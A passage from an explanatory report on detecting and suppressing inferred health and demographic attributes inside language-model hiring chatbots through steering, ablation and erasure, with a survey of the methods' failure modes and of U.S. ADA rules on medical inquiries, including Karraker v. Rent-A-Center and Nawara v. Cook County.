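The researchers then tested the models on more realistic tasks. The models read real hospital summaries and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or decided whether a patient in a written scenario should get pain medication. Each case had one version with a Black patient and one with a white patient. The researchers ablated seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, but the racial gap did not change in three of the five tests. The largest gap was for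 uterine fibroids, where the odds of answering "yes" were about 1.67 times as high for Black patients. Ablation lowered this to about 1.58. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread over more of the network and mixed with medical concepts. Two other studies fit this explanation. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, reversed the activations of individual neurons associated with race while models processed toxic statements and clinical notes. This changed some predictions, but much of the effect of race remained. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering along a race direction changed mortgage decisions even though a sparse autoencoder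 revealed no features for race.

An auditor who finds no feature for chronic illness in a hiring chatbot therefore can't conclude that illness has no effect on its summaries. If such a feature exists, ablating it might work when the chatbot invents a typical ill applicant but fail on real interviews, where signs of illness are mixed with facts about the applicant's career. Newer methods may do better. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) reports fewer errors caused by irrelevant features in clinical text, but recommends further validation before clinical use.

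### Choosing a neutral value for health

Steering a chatbot's estimate of health requires choosing a target value. One option is the average over all applicants. If 2 percent are ill, with an average component of 2, and the rest are healthy, with an average of −1, the overall average is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.94. This is almost the same as the healthy average, so moving everyone to it would mean treating everyone as healthy.

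Conversations that reveal nothing about health may not provide a neutral value either. People rarely mention that they are well, so a network may have learned to represent anyone who doesn't mention an illness as healthy. Researchers could check this by comparing these conversations with ones in which users say they are healthy. If the activations have similar components along the illness direction, the supposedly neutral value represents good health.

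Steering toward "healthy" by default could also remove warnings that some users need, such as a warning about ibuprofen for a person who takes a blood thinner. A general assistant might still give the warning because the conversation names the medicine, but the steering would make that less likely.

A test that scores each reply on its own would miss this, because the same advice may be safe for most people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) criticizes safety benchmarks for applying general standards and introduces a benchmark that accounts for the user's profile. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scores replies in real conversations twice, first without the user's background and then with a profile of chronic conditions and other circumstances gathered from the user's messages. Anyone who steers an assistant's estimate of a user's health should score its replies against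 such a profile both before and after steering.

"No condition indicated" is a better target in principle, because it describes the evidence rather than the person's body. But a network may not have a direction for it, and the attempts to steer toward "no information" about users mostly failed. Steering toward "unknown" has worked better for factual questions. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, it made models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept giving the same wrong answer. If estimates about users behave the same way, steering would mainly affect weak guesses about illness and have the least effect on the network's most confident estimates.

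In hiring, steering every applicant's health attribute to the same value matters more than which value is used, but the choice can affect the summaries. An estimate of illness may count against the tired applicant, but it also explains the two-year gap and the request for flexible mornings. If the network represents the applicant as healthy, the chatbot may attribute both to a lack of commitment. A company should therefore generate the summaries with several target values and check what reasons the chatbot gives for the gap.

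## How reliable suppression is

An edit can make a hiring chatbot's summaries fair in a test and still fail on real applicants. Information about an applicant's illness may remain in the activations in a form that the edit doesn't remove, later layers may infer the illness again, or the edit may change something else. Nearly all the evidence comes from work on other attributes and behaviors, and nobody has yet observed these failures in a health edit, so for now they are risks to test for.

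### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose that after an edit, all healthy applicants have the value 0 along some direction, while half of the ill applicants have 1 and the other half have −1. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained with the usual loss functions learns nothing from this value, but squaring it separates the groups perfectly.

Gonen and Goldberg found a similar problem in word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). Debiasing had removed the gender direction, but words with the same stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", still lay close together, so a classifier could recover the association from a word's neighbors. Kumar, Tan and Sharma reported in 2022 that a probe often relies on features that merely correlate with an attribute. Removing the direction the probe uses can damage useful information and leave the attribute in place.

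Simai and colleagues try to close this gap with a pair of small networks. The encoder e turns an activation x into an erased version z, and the decoder d rebuilds x from z and the attribute's label c. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. Training minimizes

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The first term penalizes lost information. HSIC measures any statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and λ sets its weight. The team proves that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of the attribute, then no classifier can recover the attribute from z, and z keeps everything else in x. The proof covers this ideal case, which real training may not reach.

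On the collection of short biographies used in earlier erasure studies, a classifier predicted gender from the erased BERT representations with about 56 percent accuracy, which is close to chance. Another classifier still predicted profession with about 74 percent accuracy. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier nonlinear method left profession accuracy at only 56 percent, or 61 percent when it could use the profession labels. Erasure was less complete for a small Llama model, where gender accuracy was still 63 percent and profession accuracy was about 81 percent.

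The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of all the information worth keeping, which is false for the job applicant. Suppose that 20 percent of applicants who ask for flexible mornings are ill, compared with 2 percent of the others. Any representation that keeps the request also reveals which applicants are more likely to be ill. The employer needs the request, so the most a company can aim to remove is whatever the network has inferred about illness beyond the request itself.

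Suppression is also harder in chatbots. A separate classifier can be trained on z, but a chatbot's next layer needs an ordinary activation as input, so the decoder has to rebuild one using some value for the attribute. When Simai and colleagues steered a model away from toxic text, replacing whole activations this way risked accumulating errors from token to token, so they instead added the difference between two reconstructions to the original activation. This lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, about as much as adding a simple steering vector did (0.076), and the text was somewhat more fluent. But the edited activation still includes the original one, so the guarantee no longer applies unless the reconstruction is perfect.

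### Inferring the attribute again

Erasing the representation of illness at one layer leaves the interview in the context. The next layer's attention can still combine the tiredness, the two-year gap and the flexible mornings, and the network can infer an illness from them again. The same can happen at every new token of the summary.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured a similar recovery in networks made by merging models. The researchers erased the part of the activations that came from interactions between the merged models. When they erased it at layer 3 or 8, it returned by the final layer at 99 to 100 percent of its original size and in nearly the same direction. After erasure at layer 14, 94 percent returned, and after layer 20, 84 percent. Later layers had recomputed it from inputs that the edit hadn't touched. They can recompute an estimate of a user's illness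 in the same way if its cues remain, although the component erased in this study wasn't a user attribute.

The same problem appears in the output of image generators. According to *SELECT* (2025), a model may still draw blood stains after researchers have erased "blood" from it if the prompt contains words such as "wound" and "stain".

Editing late leaves few layers to rebuild the attribute, but by then earlier layers may have used the illness to compute something else, such as an estimate that the applicant is unreliable. It is safer to edit every layer at every token, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le ablated only a few layers and acknowledge that they didn't test whether a probe could still recover the attribute afterward. The attribute may therefore have remained in the model without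 affecting its movie recommendations.

### When other components compensate

A network can also restore an output without restoring the attribute, because other components take over the work of the ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews the evidence for this. In one well-studied case, a network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When researchers ablate those heads, a backup head starts copying the name, and other heads that had been counteracting the copying do so less strongly. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger language model and called it the Hydra effect.

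Rushing and Nanda attribute part of this compensation to the rescaling that transformers apply before each step. Suppose an activation has components 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. If we ablate the first component by setting it to zero, the length falls to 4 and the second component becomes 1 after rescaling. The second component then has more influence on the output, although nothing in the network has changed to make up for the loss.

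In the hiring chatbot, one group of components might lower the recommendation because of the supposed illness, while another lowers it because of the career gap. Ablating the first group could make the second more influential, so a small change in the summary doesn't prove that the first group was unimportant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also treats setting a component to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of the same intervention, so researchers should try both before concluding that a network compensates for an ablation.

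Editing every layer also helps keep other components from compensating for the edit, which is the reason Gurgurov and colleagues give for steering at all layers. But their method edits only along chosen directions, so a component that uses a different direction can still compensate.

### Deleting the cues from the text

If the network can infer the illness again from the text, a company could remove the passages that reveal it before the chatbot processes them. This can work when the cues are easy to list. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers masked names and gendered words in short biographies and retrained a biased recruitment tool on them. The retrained tool contained less information about gender and found more of the suitable candidates.

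People's writing contains many cues that no list covers, though. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model infer attributes from the rest. Its F1 score, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. For country and gender, the model reached most of its accuracy with only the first 5 percent of a history.

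The model's errors matter as much for hiring as its successes. It mistook half of the women for men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or older. Deleting what users say about themselves doesn't stop a model from making assumptions, and it can remove the statement that would have corrected one. For example, an applicant might explain a career gap by writing "I was caring for my son, I wasn't ill". If a filter deletes that sentence because it mentions illness, the gap is left unexplained.

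Human readers can also infer attributes from filtered text. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), an automatic filter kept 120 social posts it classified as free of demographic statements. Annotators could still infer gender in 18 percent of them and education in 6 percent. Small cues can also affect models' hiring decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymized résumés that differed only in the language the candidate spoke. None of the jobs required a particular language, but all four models most often chose the version with the language associated with Chinese candidates.

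An early medical example is *PrivacyRestore*, in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine deletion with steering. Users mark sensitive phrases, such as "HIV" or "fever and diarrhea", and their device deletes them before sending the message. For each common type of symptom or diagnosis, the company running the model has trained a vector that reproduces the phrase's effect on the reply. The device combines the relevant vectors, adds random noise and sends the result R along with the shortened message. The model then adds R to the outputs u of selected attention heads at the last token:

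u′ = u + ‖u‖ · R

The method scored higher on medical and legal questions than the other privacy methods the team tested. This result shows that steering can convey a user's symptom to a model. But the method's purpose is the opposite of suppression, because the model is supposed to respond to the symptom while an eavesdropper can't read it. A hiring company that wanted to suppress the symptom would delete the phrases and send no vector.

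Both uses depend on someone recognizing the sensitive phrases. The job applicant might mark "I still get tired easily" but probably not the mention of flexible mornings, which the employer has to know about anyway.

### Proxies and side effects

A proxy is a feature that correlates with an attribute and can stand in for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting a protected attribute isn't enough to make a decision fair, because other features often contain the same information. For example, a penalty for career gaps would still disadvantage ill applicants.

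Removing the strongest proxies may not be enough either. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that several features can each pass a test for proxies and still reveal the attribute together. For example, suppose that 2 percent of applicants are ill and that tiredness, a career gap and a request for flexible mornings are each three times as common among them. One of these cues raises the probability of illness from 2 to about 6 percent. All three raise it to about 36 percent if they are otherwise independent. (The figures are invented.)

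In hiring experiments, Wang and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions. When a profile listed no work experience, this training lowered the relative selection rate of candidates with disabilities by a further 7 percent. An edit that removed the model's representation of disability might remove this extra penalty, but the ordinary penalty for missing experience would remain. Whether that penalty is acceptable depends on whether experience matters for the job, which we can't determine by measuring activations.

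Edits can also have unintended effects. In Belief Self-Distillation, steering one user attribute changed answers about the others 37 percent of the time on average. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examined side effects across 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and taking initiative, in three open models. Another model scored each behavior on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

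In these experiments, the angle between two directions predicted at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best variant of this method reached 23 percent. One reason is that side effects aren't always symmetric. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A measure of similarity, such as the angle, is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both effects correctly.

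Ong and colleagues predict side effects by estimating how an edit will spread through the later layers. For the side effects they flagged as large, they correctly predicted whether there would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. This could help a company decide what to test first, but the predictions are wrong too often to replace the tests.

### Edits that work only on average

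Steering can work on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on some individuals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and personality. Steering vectors have the intended effect on average for many behaviors, but the size of the effect varies from sample to sample, and earlier studies that Braun reviews found no effect or the opposite effect on some samples. Braun tested Llama 2 7B, an old model, so current chatbots may respond differently. A hiring company would need to know whether applicants' summaries improved on average and how many got worse.

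Braun found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of training examples gave similar directions and when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the resulting vector. Researchers can check both before steering. If the direction from healthy to ill applicants differs between diabetes and depression, a single vector for illness will probably be unreliable.

The same method can also work in one model and fail in a closely related one. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one steering strength for each method and kept it fixed, as a company would have to. A method based on differences between activations raised the share of intended answers on questions about hallucination from 58 to 84 percent in Llama 2 7B, but the share stayed at 58 percent in the 13B version. Rewording the prompt to give the 7B model a role weakened the effect, lowering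 a related score from 0.78 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 without steering.

In the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods across 500 concepts. They measured how well each method made two Gemma 2 models express a concept and what else it changed. No activation method made the models express concepts better than a written prompt did without also causing more side effects. The table shows results for the smaller model, in points on a scale from 0 to 2. The values after each slash are averages for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

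| Method | Gain in expressing the concept (English / other languages) | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Learned direction with adjustable strength, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The difference of means is the simplest way to build a health direction, and it did worst here. In other languages it had the same effect on the concept as in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency more than twice as much. If a company tested the edit only in English, applicants who write in another language could get worse summaries.

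These results concern adding a concept, which prompts are well suited to. They are weaker evidence about suppression, where instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic hiring tests. Some steering methods also do better than prompts. When Gurgurov and colleagues combined a language with a behavior, such as formal Polish, their best learned steering rules scored 82.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 72.4 for prompting and 49.6 for steering at constant strengths. The two studies used different tasks and counted different side effects, so a company can't tell from them which approach will work better for health attributes.

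### Losing useful adaptation

Yan, Wu and Le warn that suppressing age could remove recommendations that protect children, and they present their ablation as a research tool that isn't ready for use. The losses could be more serious for health attributes. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to erase a symptom from models that detect diseases, and measures the symptom's influence by the change in the diagnosis. A change like this in a medical assistant's diagnosis could harm someone.

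A hiring chatbot sometimes needs to respond to an applicant's health. If an applicant writes that they have chest pain, the chatbot should tell them to get help. To allow this, a company could apply the edit that suppresses health attributes only while the chatbot writes the recruiter's summary. It would have to recompute the conversation's activations with the edit in place, because otherwise the summary could draw on an illness the chatbot had inferred earlier. The chatbot might still ask an applicant different questions because of a supposed illness, so the company would have to test the questions as well.

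### A test for a health edit

A convincing test would use natural conversations, because probes that work on plain statements can fail on subtle cues. The test interviews should come from people who report their own health, and none of these people should have contributed data for finding the direction. Researchers should also choose the layers and steering strength before the test. Otherwise, they may report the strength that happens to work best on it.

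The next step would be to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations at later layers and at several points in the summary. An old probe may fail only because the edit moved the information somewhere that probe doesn't measure. The target for the new probes should be the accuracy achievable from the text alone rather than chance, because the request for flexible mornings remains and is weak evidence of illness. Their accuracy should also meet this target among applicants with the same career gap.

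Researchers would then compare the summaries of matched ill applicants and caregivers. They should report both the average difference and the number of pairs whose summaries became less alike.

Comparing it with a random edit of the same size shows whether the health edit's effect depends on the direction. Ablating a random direction is too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so removing it changes almost nothing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) instead uses random changes as large as the real ablation in an image model, and *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) matches the strength of its random erasures when it applies LEACE to BERT. Yan, Wu and Le's matched random edit changed the share of movies associated with race by only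 0.1 percentage points, so the larger effects they found did depend on the direction.

Researchers would also measure the chatbot's estimates of age, gender, education and reliability before and after the edit. To test medical safety, they could include conversations in which a condition changes the correct advice, such as a question about painkillers from someone who takes a blood thinner. These tests have to be large, because even if 300 such conversations produce no dangerous replies, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit).

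Finally, results should be reported separately for each condition. Suppose that 80 percent of the test interviews concern depression and 20 percent epilepsy, and that applicants with either condition start 10 points behind. An edit that closes the gap for depression but does nothing for epilepsy leaves an average gap of 2 points, which makes the edit look nearly successful.

Existing studies have met some of these requirements, but for other attributes:

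| Check | Closest existing work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural conversations | Neplenbroek and colleagues probed real conversations and tried an instruction | An edit for health tested on real users |
| Text-only floor | Garg computed one for demographic probes | A floor for a health probe |
| Probes retrained after the edit | Simai and colleagues did this for gender and race in stored representations | The same test while a chatbot writes |
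| Matched-pair outputs | Karvonen and Marks used matched résumés, and Yan, Wu and Le used matched conversations | Interviews matched except for health |
| Random edits of the same size | Yan, Wu and Le included one | A control for a health direction |
| Other attributes | Holmov and colleagues measured 12 others, and Yan, Wu and Le measured one | Effects of a health edit |
| Medical safety | None of these suppression studies tested it | The whole check |
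| Results by condition | Glazko and Yildirim compared conditions, without suppression | The whole check |

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that applied all eight checks to a single edit, for any attribute. The checks for medical safety and for separate conditions can use existing interpretability methods, but they need test conversations written or reviewed by people who know the conditions, including people who have them.

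## What the ADA says about medical inquiries

The ADA restricts when employers may seek medical information, regardless of how they use it. A company could therefore run all eight checks on its hiring chatbot and still break the law, for example by having the chatbot ask applicants whether they have any health problems.

Before Congress passed the ADA in 1990, some employers asked about medical conditions on the application form or in the interview. Rejected applicants couldn't tell whether the employer had objected to their disability, their experience or a bad reference. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA against private employers, describes this problem in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995). Congress therefore required employers to evaluate applicants' other qualifications first and allowed them to ask about health only after making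 an offer.

### Three stages of employment

The ADA's rules on medical inquiries are in section 12112(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. They cover medical examinations and disability-related inquiries, which are questions likely to elicit information about a disability. The rules change when the employer makes a conditional offer, a job offer that depends on later checks.

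| Stage | Disability-related inquiries and medical examinations | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| Before a conditional offer | Forbidden | The employer may ask whether applicants can do the job's tasks |
| After the offer, before work starts | Allowed, even if unrelated to the job | Everyone entering the same job category must get the same questions or examination |
| During employment | Allowed only if job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employees may take part in voluntary health programs |

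Before making a job offer, an employer may ask whether applicants can climb a ladder, if the job requires it, and have them show how they would do it. But it may not ask whether they have a disability, even for a good business reason. It also may not collect medical answers before the offer and read them afterward, or ask a former employer or a relative anything it couldn't ask the applicant.

After making a conditional job offer, an employer may ask about illnesses, past sick leave and general health. If some new hires report back injuries, the employer may require back examinations for those hires alone, because the examinations are medically related to their answers. If it withdraws an offer because of a disability, its reason must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. When the reason is safety, the employer must show a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable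 accommodation would sufficiently reduce. A reasonable accommodation is a change that allows a person with a disability to apply for a job or do it, such as special equipment or a different schedule.

The offer also has to be real, which means the employer has already evaluated all the non-medical information it could reasonably get. A company therefore couldn't send every applicant a "conditional offer" and then have its chatbot ask about experience and illness in the same interview. An employer may make more offers than it has vacancies if it can show that it needs to. The EEOC's example is a police department that makes 50 offers for 25 positions because it expects to revoke about half of them after medical tests and security checks.

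The ADA allows voluntary workplace health programs for current employees to include medical examinations and histories. A separate exception lets an employer with an affirmative action program for people with disabilities invite applicants to disclose a disability, as long as it explains the purpose, says that they are free to refuse, and keeps the answers separate from the application.

### Keeping medical information confidential

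Employers must keep the medical information they obtain on separate forms and in separate files. The statute allows disclosure in three cases. Supervisors may learn about necessary work restrictions and accommodations, first aid staff may learn about a condition that could require emergency treatment, and government investigators may see relevant records on request. The EEOC also allows disclosure for workers' compensation and insurance, and to people involved in the hiring decision who need the information.

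The confidentiality duty also covers information that applicants volunteer, and it continues after the employer turns them down. According to the 1995 guidance, a note that someone had a doctor's appointment isn't confidential medical information, but documentation of their diagnosis or symptoms is. The job applicant disclosed a symptom by telling the chatbot that they get tired easily, so the transcript may have to go into a separate medical file. A summary that mentions only the request for flexible mornings is safer to circulate than one that also mentions fatigue.

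### Which questions are disability-related

Under the EEOC's definition, a question doesn't have to mention disability to be a disability-related inquiry. But if a question has many possible answers and only some of them would reveal a disability, it doesn't count as one. The guidance applies this test to many common questions:

| Subject | Allowed before an offer | Forbidden before an offer |
|---|---|---|
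| Absences | How many days did you miss at your last job? | How many days were you sick? |
| A broken leg | How did you break it? | Do you expect it to heal normally? |
| Drugs | Have you ever used illegal drugs? | What medications are you taking? |
| Alcohol | Do you drink? | How much do you drink? |
| Physical ability | Can you lift the boxes this job involves? | Can you walk? |

The 1995 guidance may be out of date on which questions are allowed, because Congress broadened the definition of disability starting in 2009. The guidance allows the question about how someone broke a leg because a broken leg is normally temporary. An impairment that seemed too minor to count as a disability in 1995 may count today.

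The guidance doesn't discuss career gaps, but the hiring chatbot could probably ask the tired applicant why they were out of work for two years, since people leave work for many reasons. It couldn't ask whether they had been ill. Asking why they are tired would be riskier than asking about the gap. The applicant might answer that they have a small child, but the question follows up on a symptom and comes close to asking for a diagnosis.

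An employer doesn't break the inquiry rule when an applicant reveals an illness in answering a lawful question. But it still may not reject the applicant for the illness unless its reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The rules allow some discussion of health because accommodations require it. An employer may tell applicants what the hiring process involves and ask whether they need an accommodation for it. If someone requests one and the need isn't obvious, the employer may ask for documents from a doctor or another suitable professional.

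Before an offer, the employer generally may not ask whether an applicant will need an accommodation for the job itself, because most applicants who said yes would have disabilities. If the applicant's disability is obvious, or the applicant has volunteered that they have a disability or need an accommodation, the employer may ask. In the EEOC's example, a woman with diabetes applies for a receptionist's job and mentions that she will need breaks to take medication. The employer may ask how often and for how long, but not about her underlying condition.

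If the tired applicant's request for flexible mornings counts as voluntarily disclosing a need for an accommodation, the chatbot may ask how late they would need to start. Even if it doesn't, the chatbot can state the job's hours and ask whether the applicant can meet them.

### When a test is a medical examination

The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. To decide whether a test fits this definition, it considers eight questions:

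- Does a health care professional, or someone trained by one, give the test?
- Does such a person interpret the results?
- Did its designers intend it to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health?
- Is the employer trying to find out about the applicant's health or impairments?
- Is it invasive, for example by requiring blood or urine?
- Does it measure how well applicants perform a task, or how their bodies respond to it?
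- Do people normally take it in a medical setting?
- Does it use medical equipment?

Usually several of these factors matter, but one can be enough. For example, having applicants carry a 30-pound box for 20 feet is not a medical examination, but it becomes one if the employer takes their blood pressure afterward.

Under the ADA, a psychological test is medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder, such as depression or excessive anxiety. A test that an employer designs and uses only to measure honesty, tastes or habits is not medical. Many personality tests measure traits related both to mental disorders and to honesty, tastes or habits, which led to a dispute over promotions at a chain of furniture and appliance stores.

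### Karraker v. Rent-A-Center

The brothers Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for Rent-A-Center in Illinois. To be eligible for promotion, employees had to take a set of nine tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The MMPI has scales for depression, paranoia and mania, among other traits, and high scores on some scales can contribute to a psychiatric diagnosis. The company scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" for promotion. All three brothers had more than 12.

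Rent-A-Center argued that it used the MMPI only to measure personality. No psychologist had interpreted the results, and the company said it had scored them with a method meant for job selection rather than diagnosis. It also argued that a high score for depression could reflect the kind of sadness people feel when their team loses the World Series. The trial court accepted that this use of the test was not a medical examination.

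The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin disagreed in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). The judges asked why a company would want to deny someone a promotion for being sad on the day of the test. They reasoned that either the MMPI was a poor way to choose managers or it measured more than a passing mood. They accepted that a high score on the paranoia scale doesn't prove that someone has paranoid personality disorder, but said a person with the disorder would probably score high and could lose any chance of promotion as a result.

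The appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, concluded that the MMPI is a medical examination no matter how an employer scores it, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and it hurts the job prospects of people with mental illnesses. Rent-A-Center's use of it therefore violated the ADA, even though the MMPI was only one part of the tests. The court listed seven of the EEOC's eight factors, leaving out the one about what the employer is trying to find out, and its reasoning gave little weight to the employer's stated purpose.

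The decision has limits. Both sides had agreed to treat the promotion tests as if they came before a job offer, so the court didn't have to decide which stage applied. Rent-A-Center also didn't argue that the test was job-related and consistent with business necessity, which might have justified it for current employees. Courts outside the Seventh Circuit don't have to follow the decision. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), from the University of Michigan law review MTTLR, describes a disagreement between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over tests based on the MMPI, and sides with the Seventh.

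### Nawara v. Cook County

A person who doesn't have a disability can still sue over an unlawful medical inquiry. The Seventh Circuit relied on this rule in *Nawara v. Cook County* (April 1, 2025) and then considered what such a person can recover.

John Nawara, a correctional officer at Cook County Jail, had several heated arguments with colleagues. The sheriff's office required him to pass a fitness-for-duty examination and sign forms releasing his medical records. He refused at first, spent months on unpaid leave, and then signed. The examiners found him fit, and he went back to work in September 2017. A jury later decided that the examination and the requests for records had violated the rule for current employees, but it awarded him no damages.

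The trial court restored the seniority Nawara had lost but refused his request for back pay, because the law doesn't allow it for someone who lost work "for any reason other than discrimination". Nawara had never said that he had a disability or that the sheriff thought he had one, so the court reasoned that nobody had discriminated against him on the basis of disability.

The appeals court reversed this part of the decision. The ADA bans discrimination on the basis of disability, and section 12112(d)(1) provides that the ban "shall include medical examinations and inquiries". An unlawful examination is therefore discrimination on the basis of disability by definition, no matter who undergoes it. The court upheld the restored seniority and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider back pay.

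Nawara was an employee, so the court didn't rule on job applicants. But its reasoning probably extends to them, because it rests on a provision that introduces the rules for all three stages. Even an applicant who is only a tired parent could then have a claim if the hiring chatbot asked about illness before an offer. To get back pay, they would presumably also have to show that the question led to their rejection.

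### Screening out and disparate treatment

The ADA also forbids selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities, and it forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a disability. An employer can violate either rule without asking applicants about their health.

| Rule | What the employer does wrong | Must the applicant have a disability? | Hiring example |
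|---|---|---|---|
| Medical inquiries | Seeks medical information at the wrong stage | No | Before an offer, the chatbot asks what medications the applicant takes |
| Screening out | Uses a criterion that excludes people because of a disability, without sufficient justification | Yes | The chatbot rejects everyone with a long career gap, including someone who stopped work for treatment |
| Disparate treatment | Treats someone worse because of a disability | Yes, but a past or perceived one is enough | A recruiter rejects someone after reading that they may be chronically ill |

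The EEOC used career gaps as an example in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), a document on hiring algorithms. A chatbot that automatically rejects applicants with significant gaps may screen out a person whose gap was due to a disability. Screening someone out this way doesn't require anyone to know about the disability or intend harm. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that the person couldn't do the job even with a reasonable accommodation.

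An employer can't rule out this kind of violation by comparing group averages. Vendors often call a tool "bias-free" after checking that its average results are similar for different races or sexes. The EEOC warns that this check doesn't work for disability, because each disability is different and a person can fail an assessment because of a disability even if others do well. Even a test that accurately predicts most people's performance can be wrong about a particular person. For example, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder might score badly on a test of ignoring distractions but do the job well at a quiet workstation.

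Whether a decision is disparate treatment depends on the reason for it. The ADA's definition of disability includes being regarded as having an impairment, so rejecting a healthy person because the employer believes they are ill can be disparate treatment. The ADA also forbids excluding someone because of the known disability of a person they have a relationship with. An applicant rejected because they take a disabled parent to a clinic could therefore have a claim.

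One decision can violate several of these rules. Suppose the chatbot asks about medication before an offer and the recruiter rejects an applicant because of the answer. The question violates the inquiry rule, and the rejection may be disparate treatment. The question would be unlawful even if the recruiter ignored the answer.

### The EEOC's document on algorithms

In its 2022 document, the EEOC also says that an employer may violate the ADA if its software asks disability-related questions or conducts what amounts to a medical examination before a conditional offer, even if the applicant has no disability. Its broadest statement is that using any algorithmic tool "that could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions" before such an offer would violate these restrictions.

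According to the document, not every tool that asks for health-related information makes a disability-related inquiry or conducts a medical examination. For example, a personality test can ask whether friends describe the applicant as generally optimistic without making a disability-related inquiry, even though the answer might be related to some mental health diagnoses. But if someone with major depression loses the job because of their answer, the test may have screened them out unlawfully. The document doesn't discuss estimates that exist only in a network's activations.

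The EEOC advises employers to ask vendors to confirm that a tool doesn't seek information about applicants' health, except in connection with an accommodation request. It also recommends directly measuring the abilities a job requires instead of inferring them from correlated traits.

This document is no longer on the EEOC's website. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that the agency removed it after Andrea Lucas became acting chair, and Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) also lists it as removed. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that a check of the site on March 21, 2026 found a page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA", but its link to the document led to an error message. The article dates the removal to January 2025 and describes it as part of a general rollback of the previous administration's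 policies rather than a separate decision about AI.

Removing the document didn't change employers' legal duties. The EEOC had stated in the text that the document did not have the force of law and only explained existing requirements. The main effect of the removal is that the EEOC no longer publicly explains how it applies the inquiry rule to software.

A related Justice Department document, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, was still online in 2026. It isn't binding either, but it warns employers not to use hiring technology to seek medical information unlawfully and refers readers to the EEOC's 1995 guidance for details.

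### What binds employers now

Employers have to follow the ADA and the EEOC's regulations under it. The regulation on permitted examinations, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *1630.14 Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted*, sets the same standards for new hires and employees described above. Courts interpret both the statute and the regulations, and federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin have to follow *Karraker* and *Nawara*.

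The 1995 guidance is still on the EEOC's website. It states the agency's position and doesn't bind courts, but they can draw on it, as the Seventh Circuit did when defining a medical examination.

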